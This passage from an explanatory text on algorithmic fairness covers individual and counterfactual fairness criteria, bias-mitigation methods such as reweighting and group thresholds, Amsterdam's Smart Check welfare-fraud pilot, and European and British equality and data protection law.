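Group measures are averages, so they can be equal while individuals are treated unequally, even if the records are perfect. Suppose an employer can interview 20 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, J and K. In each group, 20 applicants are strong because of a degree, 20 are equally strong because of their experience, and 60 are weak.

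| | Invited from group J | Invited from group K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong, with a degree | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Strong, with experience instead | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Weak | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Both groups have a selection rate of 20 percent, a true positive rate of 50 percent, a false positive rate of zero and a predictive value of 100 percent. Yet among strong applicants with experience and no degree, only those in K get an interview. Ferrara warns that the same can happen with learned models when a bias for a group on one input cancels out a bias against it on another.

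An employer can also meet a group target in bad faith. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that selects unqualified members of a minority to keep selection rates equal, then cites their poor results as a reason to reject the group in future.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues propose comparing people in pairs. Their rule needs a measure of the distance *d* between any two people, designed for the decision in question. For a yes-or-no decision, with distances from 0 to 1, the rule is:

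difference between the chances that *x* and *y* are selected ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

If two claimants are 0.1 apart and an agency checks one of them with 70 percent probability, it must check the other with a probability between 60 and 80 percent. Within these limits, the agency can choose the method that best serves its purposes.

The rule excludes most sharp thresholds. Suppose the distance between two welfare applicants is five times the difference between their risk scores, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 0.55 and 0.57 are then 0.1 apart, but Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 would send only the higher-scoring one to an investigator. To comply, the city could make the chance of an investigation rise steadily with the score, from zero at 0.46 to 100 percent at 0.66. The two applicants' chances would then be 45 and 55 percent. This amounts to a lottery, which some applicants may find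 no fairer than a cut-off.

A more serious problem is that the rule's result depends on who defines the distance. In the earlier example, the employer's test is more reliable for group E than for group F. If similar people are those with the same test score, the employer must treat an applicant from E and an applicant from F alike when both score 80. But if similarity means having the same predicted ability, the applicant from F, whose prediction is 62, resembles someone from E who scored only 65. The rule allows either definition, so it does not determine which applicant has a justified complaint. True ability would be a better basis, but nobody can observe it.

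*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that defining the distance measure would already require solving a difficult fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that people disagree about what similarity means as well as how to measure it. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want a regulator or civil rights organisation to set the measure and keep it open to public debate. This would at least let people contest a choice that organisations now make privately.

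Others have tried to derive the distance between individuals from human judgement. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a "fair-minded" arbiter about a limited number of cases and generalising from the answers. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to learn the distance from people's judgements about COMPAS cases. Any prejudice in these human judgements would become part of the measure.

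The rule also gives little protection to people whom the measure places far apart. Dwork and colleagues give an example, applied here to 1,000 people. A minority has 100 members, 90 of them with low credit scores, and 90 of the other 900 people also have low scores. A lender shows everyone with a low score an advert so hostile that they take their business elsewhere. The lender has treated similar people identically but driven away 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal group rates and applying the distance rule strictly only within each group.

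### Changing ethnicity and letting the consequences follow

Counterfactual fairness compares how a person fared with how the same person would have fared in another group, so it does not require finding a similar person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) works this out with a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect.

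Take a hypothetical lender that accepts applicants with a credit score of at least 630. In its diagram, one arrow runs from ethnicity to neighbourhood, because housing is segregated, and another from ethnicity to income, because employers discriminate. Further arrows run from neighbourhood and income to the credit score. Payment habits also affect the score, but ethnicity does not affect them. The equations are:

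income = €40,000 in group A or €30,000 in group B + personal difference

score = 500 + 2 per €1,000 of income + 40 for living in the north + points for payment habits

An applicant from group B lives in the south, earns €34,000 and has a score of 600. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer what is particular to her. She earns €4,000 more than is typical for her group, and her payment habits are worth 600 − 500 − 68 = 32 points.
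2. Change her ethnicity to A.
3. Recalculate everything that follows from it. She now earns €44,000 and, according to the model, lives in the north, so her score is 500 + 88 + 40 + 32 = 660.

The lender refuses her but would have accepted her if she had belonged to A. The decision is therefore not counterfactually fair, although ethnicity does not appear in the formula for the score.

The lender could object that income is relevant because it affects whether the applicant can repay. *SPARC* (2024) argues that forbidding every influence of a trait can be too restrictive when some of that influence is legitimate. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) avoids this by changing the trait only along the paths considered unfair. The table shows how the result depends on which paths are included.

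| What changes along with her ethnicity | Score | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Nothing | 600 | Refused |
| Income | 620 | Refused |
| Neighbourhood | 640 | Accepted |
| Income and neighbourhood | 660 | Accepted |

The lender has treated her unfairly if only the neighbourhood path is unfair, but not if only the income path is, because she would have been 10 points short anyway. The diagram cannot show which paths are unfair. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), that depends on ethical standards and the context.

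The first row corresponds to situation testing, which compares matched people who differ only in the protected trait. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. Researchers randomly put Black- or white-sounding names on CVs and sent them to employers, and the CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Such a test needs no causal diagram and can give strong evidence of direct discrimination. But the lender would pass it, because someone from A with the same income, neighbourhood and payment habits would also score 600. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) combines the two approaches. In the lender example, it would compare how the lender treats people like the applicant with how it treats people from A who earn about €44,000 and live in the north.

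#### Building a counterfactually fair score

The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair score is to use only facts that the protected trait does not influence. The lender could use the applicant's payment habits and the €4,000 by which her income exceeds what is typical for her group, but it has to know her ethnicity to calculate these.

Kusner and colleagues use an imagined car insurer to show how information about ethnicity can help make pricing fairer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the car's colour overcharges this group. If it uses colour and ethnicity together in a simple linear model, it can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car and charge only for aggression.

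They also tested the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that the test scores and both sets of grades depended partly on race and sex and partly on an unobserved quality, "knowledge", which was itself independent of race and sex. Predictions based on estimated knowledge had an error about 6 percent larger than predictions that used all the inputs, including race and sex. Another version, based on how far students' results differed from those expected for their race and sex, had an error about 5 percent larger.

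The loss of accuracy was small, but nobody can check the model's assumption that knowledge is unrelated to race. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments generally cannot show which is right. Two lenders using different equations could therefore reach different decisions about the same applicant without the data revealing a mistake by either.

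*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) raises another objection. In a model like the lender's, payment habits and personal differences in income are distributed identically in both groups. A score based only on these will also be distributed identically, so the lender will accept the same share of each group. If the groups repay at different rates, the score will generally violate equalised odds. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of conflict. They argue that if ethnicity affects who defaults, for instance because prejudiced employers keep people out of work, a lender should not treat recorded defaults as the right target.

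### Whether race can change while the rest stays fixed

These tests treat ethnicity as a variable at the start of a causal diagram that a researcher can change. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this misunderstands what race is. She holds that racial categories consist of social relations formed by slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity. On this view, where people live and what work they can get are part of what race is, and a comparison that holds them fixed reduces race to skin colour or a name. Her objection is separate from the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race, which experiments with CVs avoid.

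She adds that the word "discrimination" both describes and condemns an act, just as "chivalry" both describes and praises one. Calling a decision discriminatory requires a view of what the social category involves and of what would be fair given that, and a causal estimate cannot supply either.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the argument against causal diagrams, which assume that a researcher can change one arrow without changing the others. They imagine a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. A researcher could replace Mass with Saturday services at a temple and assume that "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. This makes no sense if attending Mass is part of what makes someone Catholic.

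Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see the same mistake in the standard analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments and arose overall because more women applied to competitive ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a direct arrow from sex to admission, which he treats as discrimination, and an indirect path through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the idea of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means socially, so a researcher cannot remove it and still study the same category. Path-specific methods do not avoid the problem, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), because they still change the value of race at the top of the diagram.

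Kusner and colleagues defend causal tests by treating a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, which may be impossible to make together in practice. Other defenders study the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can vary by changing the name on a file. But the name can also change how people interpret the rest of the file. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, discusses Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of a prosecutor reading about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find a Black arrestee there "expected" and a white one "unexpected", so the location means something different in each file.

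Mossé and colleagues describe race as a higher-level category made up of more specific features, much as red covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird that pecks at red objects pecks at a crimson one, it is true both that it did so because the object was crimson and that it did so because the object was red. To change race in their model, a researcher changes some of the features that constitute it and must state which ones. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this choice involves moral judgement.

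Leavitt rejects the assumption that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. A study can also let other traits vary as they do between the groups, and a suitable randomised experiment can measure either effect. He reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He found no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but a clear one when he let those traits differ between Hispanic and other candidates.

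These replies show that causal models can represent more than the effect of a name or skin colour, but someone still has to decide which differences belong in the comparison. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that experiments with CVs can reveal discrimination, because most people believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. People agree much less about whether a lender should disregard income differences caused by other people's discrimination.

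### Rules about which inputs to use

Procedural criteria concern how a model reaches its decisions. The simplest prohibit certain inputs. For example, a city could exclude caseworkers' remarks on claimants' appearance, even if those remarks helped predict fraud. Such a rule is easy to check, but excluding an input does not remove a trait's influence if other inputs act as proxies for it.

Ferrara proposes a test that also covers proxies. An auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess people's group from these contributions. If it does better than chance, the first model fails the test. The test would catch an employer that counted degrees only for group J and experience only for group K. But it is very strict. In the earlier example, irregular working hours predicted overpayment equally well in groups A and B but were three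 times as common in B. The second model could use the contribution of irregular hours to guess who was in B, so the agency's model would fail for using working hours at all.

People affected by such systems may care about inputs that experts overlook. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a credit model with 20 inputs. The participants wrote 47 criteria. Twelve people wrote 18 criteria that concerned procedure, and nine of them wrote 10 that excluded inputs altogether. One participant wanted to remove gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Others allowed gender in the data but required it to have no weight, or wanted credit history to count most.

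The participants also looked beyond the usual protected traits when they compared outcomes. Of the 15 criteria that applied a standard measure unchanged, only two concerned age or gender. One of the others required that creditworthy people in unskilled jobs be as likely to get a good rating as creditworthy people in other jobs.

The study was small, covered only credit and recruited participants through a university, so it cannot show how common these views are. The researchers had also explained eight standard measures and the idea of protected traits to participants beforehand. However, the software did not prompt people to ask for exclusions, since it had no option for excluding inputs and the researchers had to program these criteria by hand.

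Excluding whether someone has a telephone from lending decisions is hard to explain as a way to equalise groups. One participant wanted decisions to rest on savings and salary because these show whether someone can repay. That is an objection to using irrelevant information, regardless of how it affects group rates. But a ban on using ethnicity or gender can also prevent a correction like the car insurer's.

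## Reducing disparities in a working system

A developer who finds that a score treats groups unequally can change the training data, the training itself or the thresholds. Each method uses information about group membership at some stage, so an organisation that has never recorded ethnicity or sex may be unable to use any of them.

### Weights, constraints and thresholds

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, which comes from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders:

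weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

In the worked example, half of the 2,000 claimants are in group B, and the agency has overpaid 300 people, or 15 percent. If overpayment were unrelated to group, 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5 percent of all claimants would be overpaid members of B. The actual share is 200 in 2,000, or 10 percent, so each overpaid member of B gets a weight of 0.075 ÷ 0.10 = 0.75.

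| Cases × weight | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overpaid | 100 × 1.5 = 150 | 200 × 0.75 = 150 |
| Not overpaid | 900 × 0.944 = 850 | 800 × 1.0625 = 850 |

Both groups now appear to have an overpayment rate of 15 percent. In the earlier comparison of surnames and working hours, these weights would make the surname useless as a predictor. Irregular hours would still predict overpayment, with weighted rates of 28 percent for people who work them and 6 percent for everyone else. The model would therefore still flag more people in B, though fewer than before.

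A fairness constraint changes what the computer tries to achieve in training. One version adds a penalty for inequality to the usual goal of making few errors:

quantity to minimise = error rate + penalty × gap in selection rates

The agency's current model makes 300 errors, an error rate of 15 percent, and has a gap of 10 percentage points. Another model might make 320 errors, or 16 percent, and have a gap of 2 points. With a penalty of 0.2 for each point of the gap, the current model scores 15 + 2 = 17 and the other scores 16 + 0.4 = 16.4, so training would select the other, which has the lower score. But a model that flagged nobody would score lower still, at 15, because it would miss all 300 overpayments, an error rate of 15 percent, and have no gap. The agency would therefore also have to specify how many overpayments the model must find.

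Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves the model unchanged. With the three-level score from the earlier example, the agency could check 15 percent of each group by choosing 150 of the 200 high scorers in B, and all 100 high scorers plus a random 50 of the 220 medium scorers in A. It would make 300 checks, as before, but find about 132 overpayments instead of 150. An honest person's chance of being checked would fall from 12.5 to 9.4 percent in B and rise from 5.6 to 10.3 percent in A.

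Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a wide range of group fairness measures, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's goals all amount to separate thresholds for each group, whichever of the three methods the developer uses. In one of their examples, a model trained under a constraint behaved as if it had separate thresholds although it had no access to the protected trait.

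### What the developer has to know about people

Reweighting and constraints require the developer to know the group of everyone in the training data, but the finished model can run without this information. Separate thresholds require knowing each new applicant's group. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which can be direct discrimination.

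Testing whether any method worked requires comparing groups. DWP could test its advances model for only one protected trait, and DUO needed the national statistics office to find out which groups it had been checking. Organisations often avoid asking people about their ethnicity or health, and European law lets them use such data for testing only under certain conditions.

American lenders generally lack data on their customers' race, except for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders instead estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Regulators have accepted the estimates, which gives lenders a reason not to ask. Lenders usually have no comparable method for estimating national origin or disability.

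Sometimes the organisation that holds the data can run tests for outsiders. Amsterdam did this for the investigation described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

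### Equally accurate models with different disparities

For most prediction tasks, many models are about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with two models that each classify 80 percent of people correctly but make errors on different people, so their disparities differ.

The benefit agency might find a second model that catches the same numbers of overpayments and still wrongly flags 150 people, but with 70 in A and 80 in B instead of 50 and 100. The false positive rates would be 7.8 percent in A and 10 percent in B, instead of 5.6 and 12.5 percent. The agency would lose nothing, but 20 more honest people in A would face a check.

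A developer can look for a less discriminatory model by retraining with different inputs, settings or random starting values and comparing the results. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that with some effort a company can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than its first one, even though finding the least discriminatory one is hard. In the United States, a company can be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

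Developers who search many models for the smallest gap between groups can easily overestimate the improvement. If they measure the gap for 1,000 models and each measurement has a random error of about one percentage point, the smallest measured gap may be around three points too low by chance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) therefore proposes judging models by how they are likely to perform on new people, not by their results on one dataset.

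A developer searching for a less discriminatory model also has to decide when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a statistical problem in which the developer keeps retraining until there is good evidence that further attempts are unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement. They tested the approach on credit and housing data.

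Even a successful search may lower unfairness on one measure while raising it on another, as Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies for scores with the same mean squared error. A search can achieve less with very accurate models, because they make few errors that could fall on different people instead.

### How lenders search in practice

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades to meet legal and regulatory expectations. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about this testing. Lenders typically review a model's inputs first, and some sort them into green, yellow and red lists. They also test high-risk models, such as those used to decide who gets a loan, for disparate impact. If the disparity exceeds a lender's own limit, the lender looks for a less discriminatory model.

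Most interviewees mainly used "drop-one" analysis, in which a team removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk. This can work for a simple model with one obvious proxy, but it works badly when many inputs carry the same information. Several interviewees considered it outdated. A few firms instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1 to 2 percent of the best.

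Many firms accepted almost no loss of performance to reduce a disparity. One interviewee described modellers who, with a baseline of 0.5 on a common performance measure, would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. The same person pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side makes the final decision and can reject the fair-lending team's advice.

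Fear of disparate treatment claims makes it harder to search for less discriminatory models. Many lenders withhold demographic data from their model builders and give it to a separate compliance team. One engineer said that the builders could not see the discrimination test results either, so they were told to change the model without knowing how. Another lender gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could use it, because after 150 attempts they would in effect be using the demographic data.

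The interviews suggest that weak search methods and a low tolerance for lost performance are often greater obstacles than a shortage of alternative models. They do not show how much these programmes reduced disparities. They also did not cover small lenders, and Black and colleagues conducted them before recent changes in American regulation.

### The cost in accuracy

Opponents of fairness constraints argue that they harm the public by making predictions worse, for instance when courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. They trained a series of models and required some of them to rate Black and non-Black defendants as high risk at similar rates. The model with the smallest gap between those rates was 30.93 percent less accurate for Black defendants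 than the most accurate model, and 4.51 percent less accurate for non-Black defendants.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute this apparently large loss of accuracy to the label. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but the data record arrests. Black people account for 29 percent of American drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. A model that predicts arrests less accurately could therefore predict crimes just as well, or better.

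This is a good reason not to treat lost accuracy as lost safety, but it does not show that making the system fairer has no downside. Equal rates would correct the label only if the groups' real rates of offending were about equal, and nobody has a complete record of offences.

The figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the outcome by COMPAS's own score, counting 6 to 10 as high risk, so the losses seem to measure disagreement with COMPAS, not with later arrests. In a separate comparison with reoffending over two years, total errors rose from 321 to 424. The paper's explanation of which kind of error increased contradicts its own definitions.

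Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also summarise an earlier study, co-written by one of them, of American mortgage applications. A constraint narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. The model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and about 6 percent more of the others. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But accuracy here measured agreement with the lenders' past decisions, so the study cannot show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid.

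How much accuracy a system loses when it is made fairer depends partly on what the label records. When a label is known to be distorted, replacing it may be better than adding a fairness constraint, as Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment with the health score showed.

### Equality by making someone worse off

Suppose a screening test finds 90 percent of cancers in one group and 75 percent in another. A hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring some positive results in the first group. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to the view that equality is all that matters. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often do this by default, because they measure only the gap between groups, not how well each group fares, and that the resulting harm is avoidable.

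Ionescu and colleagues show how easily reweighting can narrow a gap between groups by making errors more common in one of them. They simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several situations. In one, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5 percent of its members had the outcome, which could be a disease, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The unweighted model missed 30.7 percent of the minority's cases and a larger share of the majority's. Reweighting reduced the gap from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose to 36.8 percent, which means about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members.

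Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have concluded the method had worked. Small groups lose most because the weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall average, which is closer to the majority's. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its missed cases rose by only 2 points. The simulations assume the records are correct. If doctors had overlooked many cases in a group, raising its predicted risk could correct a mistake.

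Equalising predictive values can favour weaker applicants. If 80 percent of an employer's hires from one group succeed and 60 percent from another, the employer can narrow the gap by rejecting the first group's strongest applicants. Wilms and Heitz show that under some fairness measures, the optimal rule selects people who are less likely to succeed over those who are more likely to.

Their framework also covers goals that don't reward making a group worse off, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible or guaranteeing every group a minimum. These goals work best when one group can gain without another losing, as with a more accurate cancer test. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors has less freedom. If it spares someone in B a check, it must either check someone else or make fewer checks overall. Moving some checks to A is redistribution rather than levelling down,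 but the distinction may not matter to honest people in A who are checked as a result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a fraud model meant to be a fair alternative to systems like Rotterdam's. Smart Check screened new welfare applications and selected which ones to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing it in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and it wanted to investigate fewer people while finding errors more often. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

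The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included whether applicants had received benefits before, what assets they had and how many addresses were on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain.

Amsterdam sought advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and others, who all approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, objected. In response, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It wrote that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate.

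#### The first tests

The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This is different from the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
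| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. On the city's chosen measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

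The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

#### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past applications had warranted an investigation and more to Western applicants in the same position. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted one. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests it also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

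The correction had side effects. It substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this difference grew too. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently, and it had not tried to correct the bias against men.

Amsterdam then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

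The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to flag.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The model may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city did not reweight by sex, so overcorrection does not directly explain the change for women. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, or the investigators who judged the flags may have shared the caseworkers' tendencies. Chance is another possibility. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 18.3 percent of them and 15 percent of the men, a difference that large would arise about one time in 13 even if the model treated both sexes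 alike.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

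#### Whether the experiment failed

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project was a bad idea from the start. Before the pilot, he warned that reweighting by migration background could leave a model unfair to subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by predictions based on past behaviour at all. In his view, Amsterdam had built a system it should not have used, even though it followed all the usual advice on responsible AI.

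People who worked on Smart Check drew other conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, objected that returning to caseworkers' decisions was also a choice, and that those decisions had many of the same problems. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials.

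The testing partly worked, because Amsterdam discovered the problem within months and stopped the pilot. Rotterdam, by contrast, had used its model for years without ever testing whether it flagged vulnerable groups too often. But Amsterdam's tests before the pilot had been falsely reassuring, and the city learned this only by using the model on people whose applications were at stake. It could have first run the corrected model on new applications without acting on the results, as it had done with the original.

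One short pilot of one model cannot show that fair fraud prediction is impossible. A higher threshold could have reduced the excess flags. The stronger argument against continuing was that the model found errors no more reliably than caseworkers did, so the city would have had little reason to use it even if it had treated every group equally.

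## What European and British law requires

No European or British law specifies which rates an agency must equalise between groups, so Amsterdam had to decide for itself which gap to close. Four bodies of law can apply to a risk score at the same time. Equality law forbids certain disadvantages, data protection law regulates the personal data used to produce the score, and human rights law limits how far the state may intrude on private life. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds technical duties for some systems.

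### Proving and justifying indirect discrimination

EU equality law consists mainly of directives, which member states must turn into national law. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers work, social security, education, and goods and services. A claim of indirect discrimination under the directive requires a neutral rule that would put people of some ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", but it does not require that the organisation intended this.

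A claimant has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the organisation, which can show that there was no disadvantage or that the disadvantage was justified. This helps people who challenge a risk score, since they usually know only their own case while the organisation has everyone's results.

Statistics can establish the disadvantage, but EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths ratio. The *Seymour-Smith* case (1999) shows why a fixed threshold would be awkward. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and in 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met this condition. The EU Court of Justice doubted that this gap was enough by itself, but said a smaller one could be if it lasted for years. The House of Lords then held that the rule did disadvantage women, but that the government had justified it.

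The ratio of those shares is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths test, although women were 1.4 times as likely as men to lack protection. A fixed limit could hide that difference, and it would not account for how many people the figures cover, how long the gap has lasted or how much harm the rule does.

Many cases therefore depend on whether the agency can justify its rule. Finding overpayments is almost always a legitimate aim, but the agency must also show that the rule helps to find them (suitability), that no milder method would work (necessity), and that the benefit outweighs the harm (proportionality).

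Direct discrimination is much harder to defend, even with accurate statistics. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the data supported the difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for using sex to make risk estimates more accurate would therefore fail in European insurance.

### Poverty and other gaps in protection

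The EU directives protect some traits more widely than others. They forbid discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment and training. A benefit score that disadvantages young people therefore falls outside them, although national law may cover it. The Race Equality Directive also excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The Court held that country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

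No EU directive prohibits discrimination against people because they are poor, so a claimant whom a model flags for trouble paying bills cannot complain about that alone. The European Convention on Human Rights mentions "social origin" and "property", but courts usually give governments more freedom on economic and social policy than on race.

One way round this is to show that poverty acts as a proxy for a protected trait. *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' assessment framework for risk profiling, lists both low income and receipt of benefits as proxies for ethnicity. The College is the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the equality body that also ruled on Meta's job adverts.

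Someone outside the ethnic group may also be able to use this argument. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The Court allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to complain, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. By the same logic, a poor claimant of Dutch origin might be able to challenge an income-based profile that mostly affects migrants, though the argument fails wherever poverty and ethnicity are unrelated.

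### Data protection and automated decisions

The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. Recital 71 adds that those who profile people should use suitable statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. The accuracy rule is binding, and Rotterdam's language field would be hard to reconcile with it, because half the people had a code whose meaning the city did not know.

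Article 9 forbids the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly, for example a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. The article makes it harder to profile people by ethnicity, but also harder to check whether a profile discriminates by ethnicity. Sex, age, nationality and income are not on the list, so an organisation needs no exception to test whether a profile treats people differently by those characteristics.

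Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

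#### Two judgments on credit scores

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only general information, arguing that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the result, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

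The judgment does not settle how Article 22 applies to a fraud score that only selects people for a check. A letter asking for a document may not have a significant effect, but stopping someone's benefit clearly does. The College notes that the judgment also raises the question of how explicitly a law must authorise profiling.

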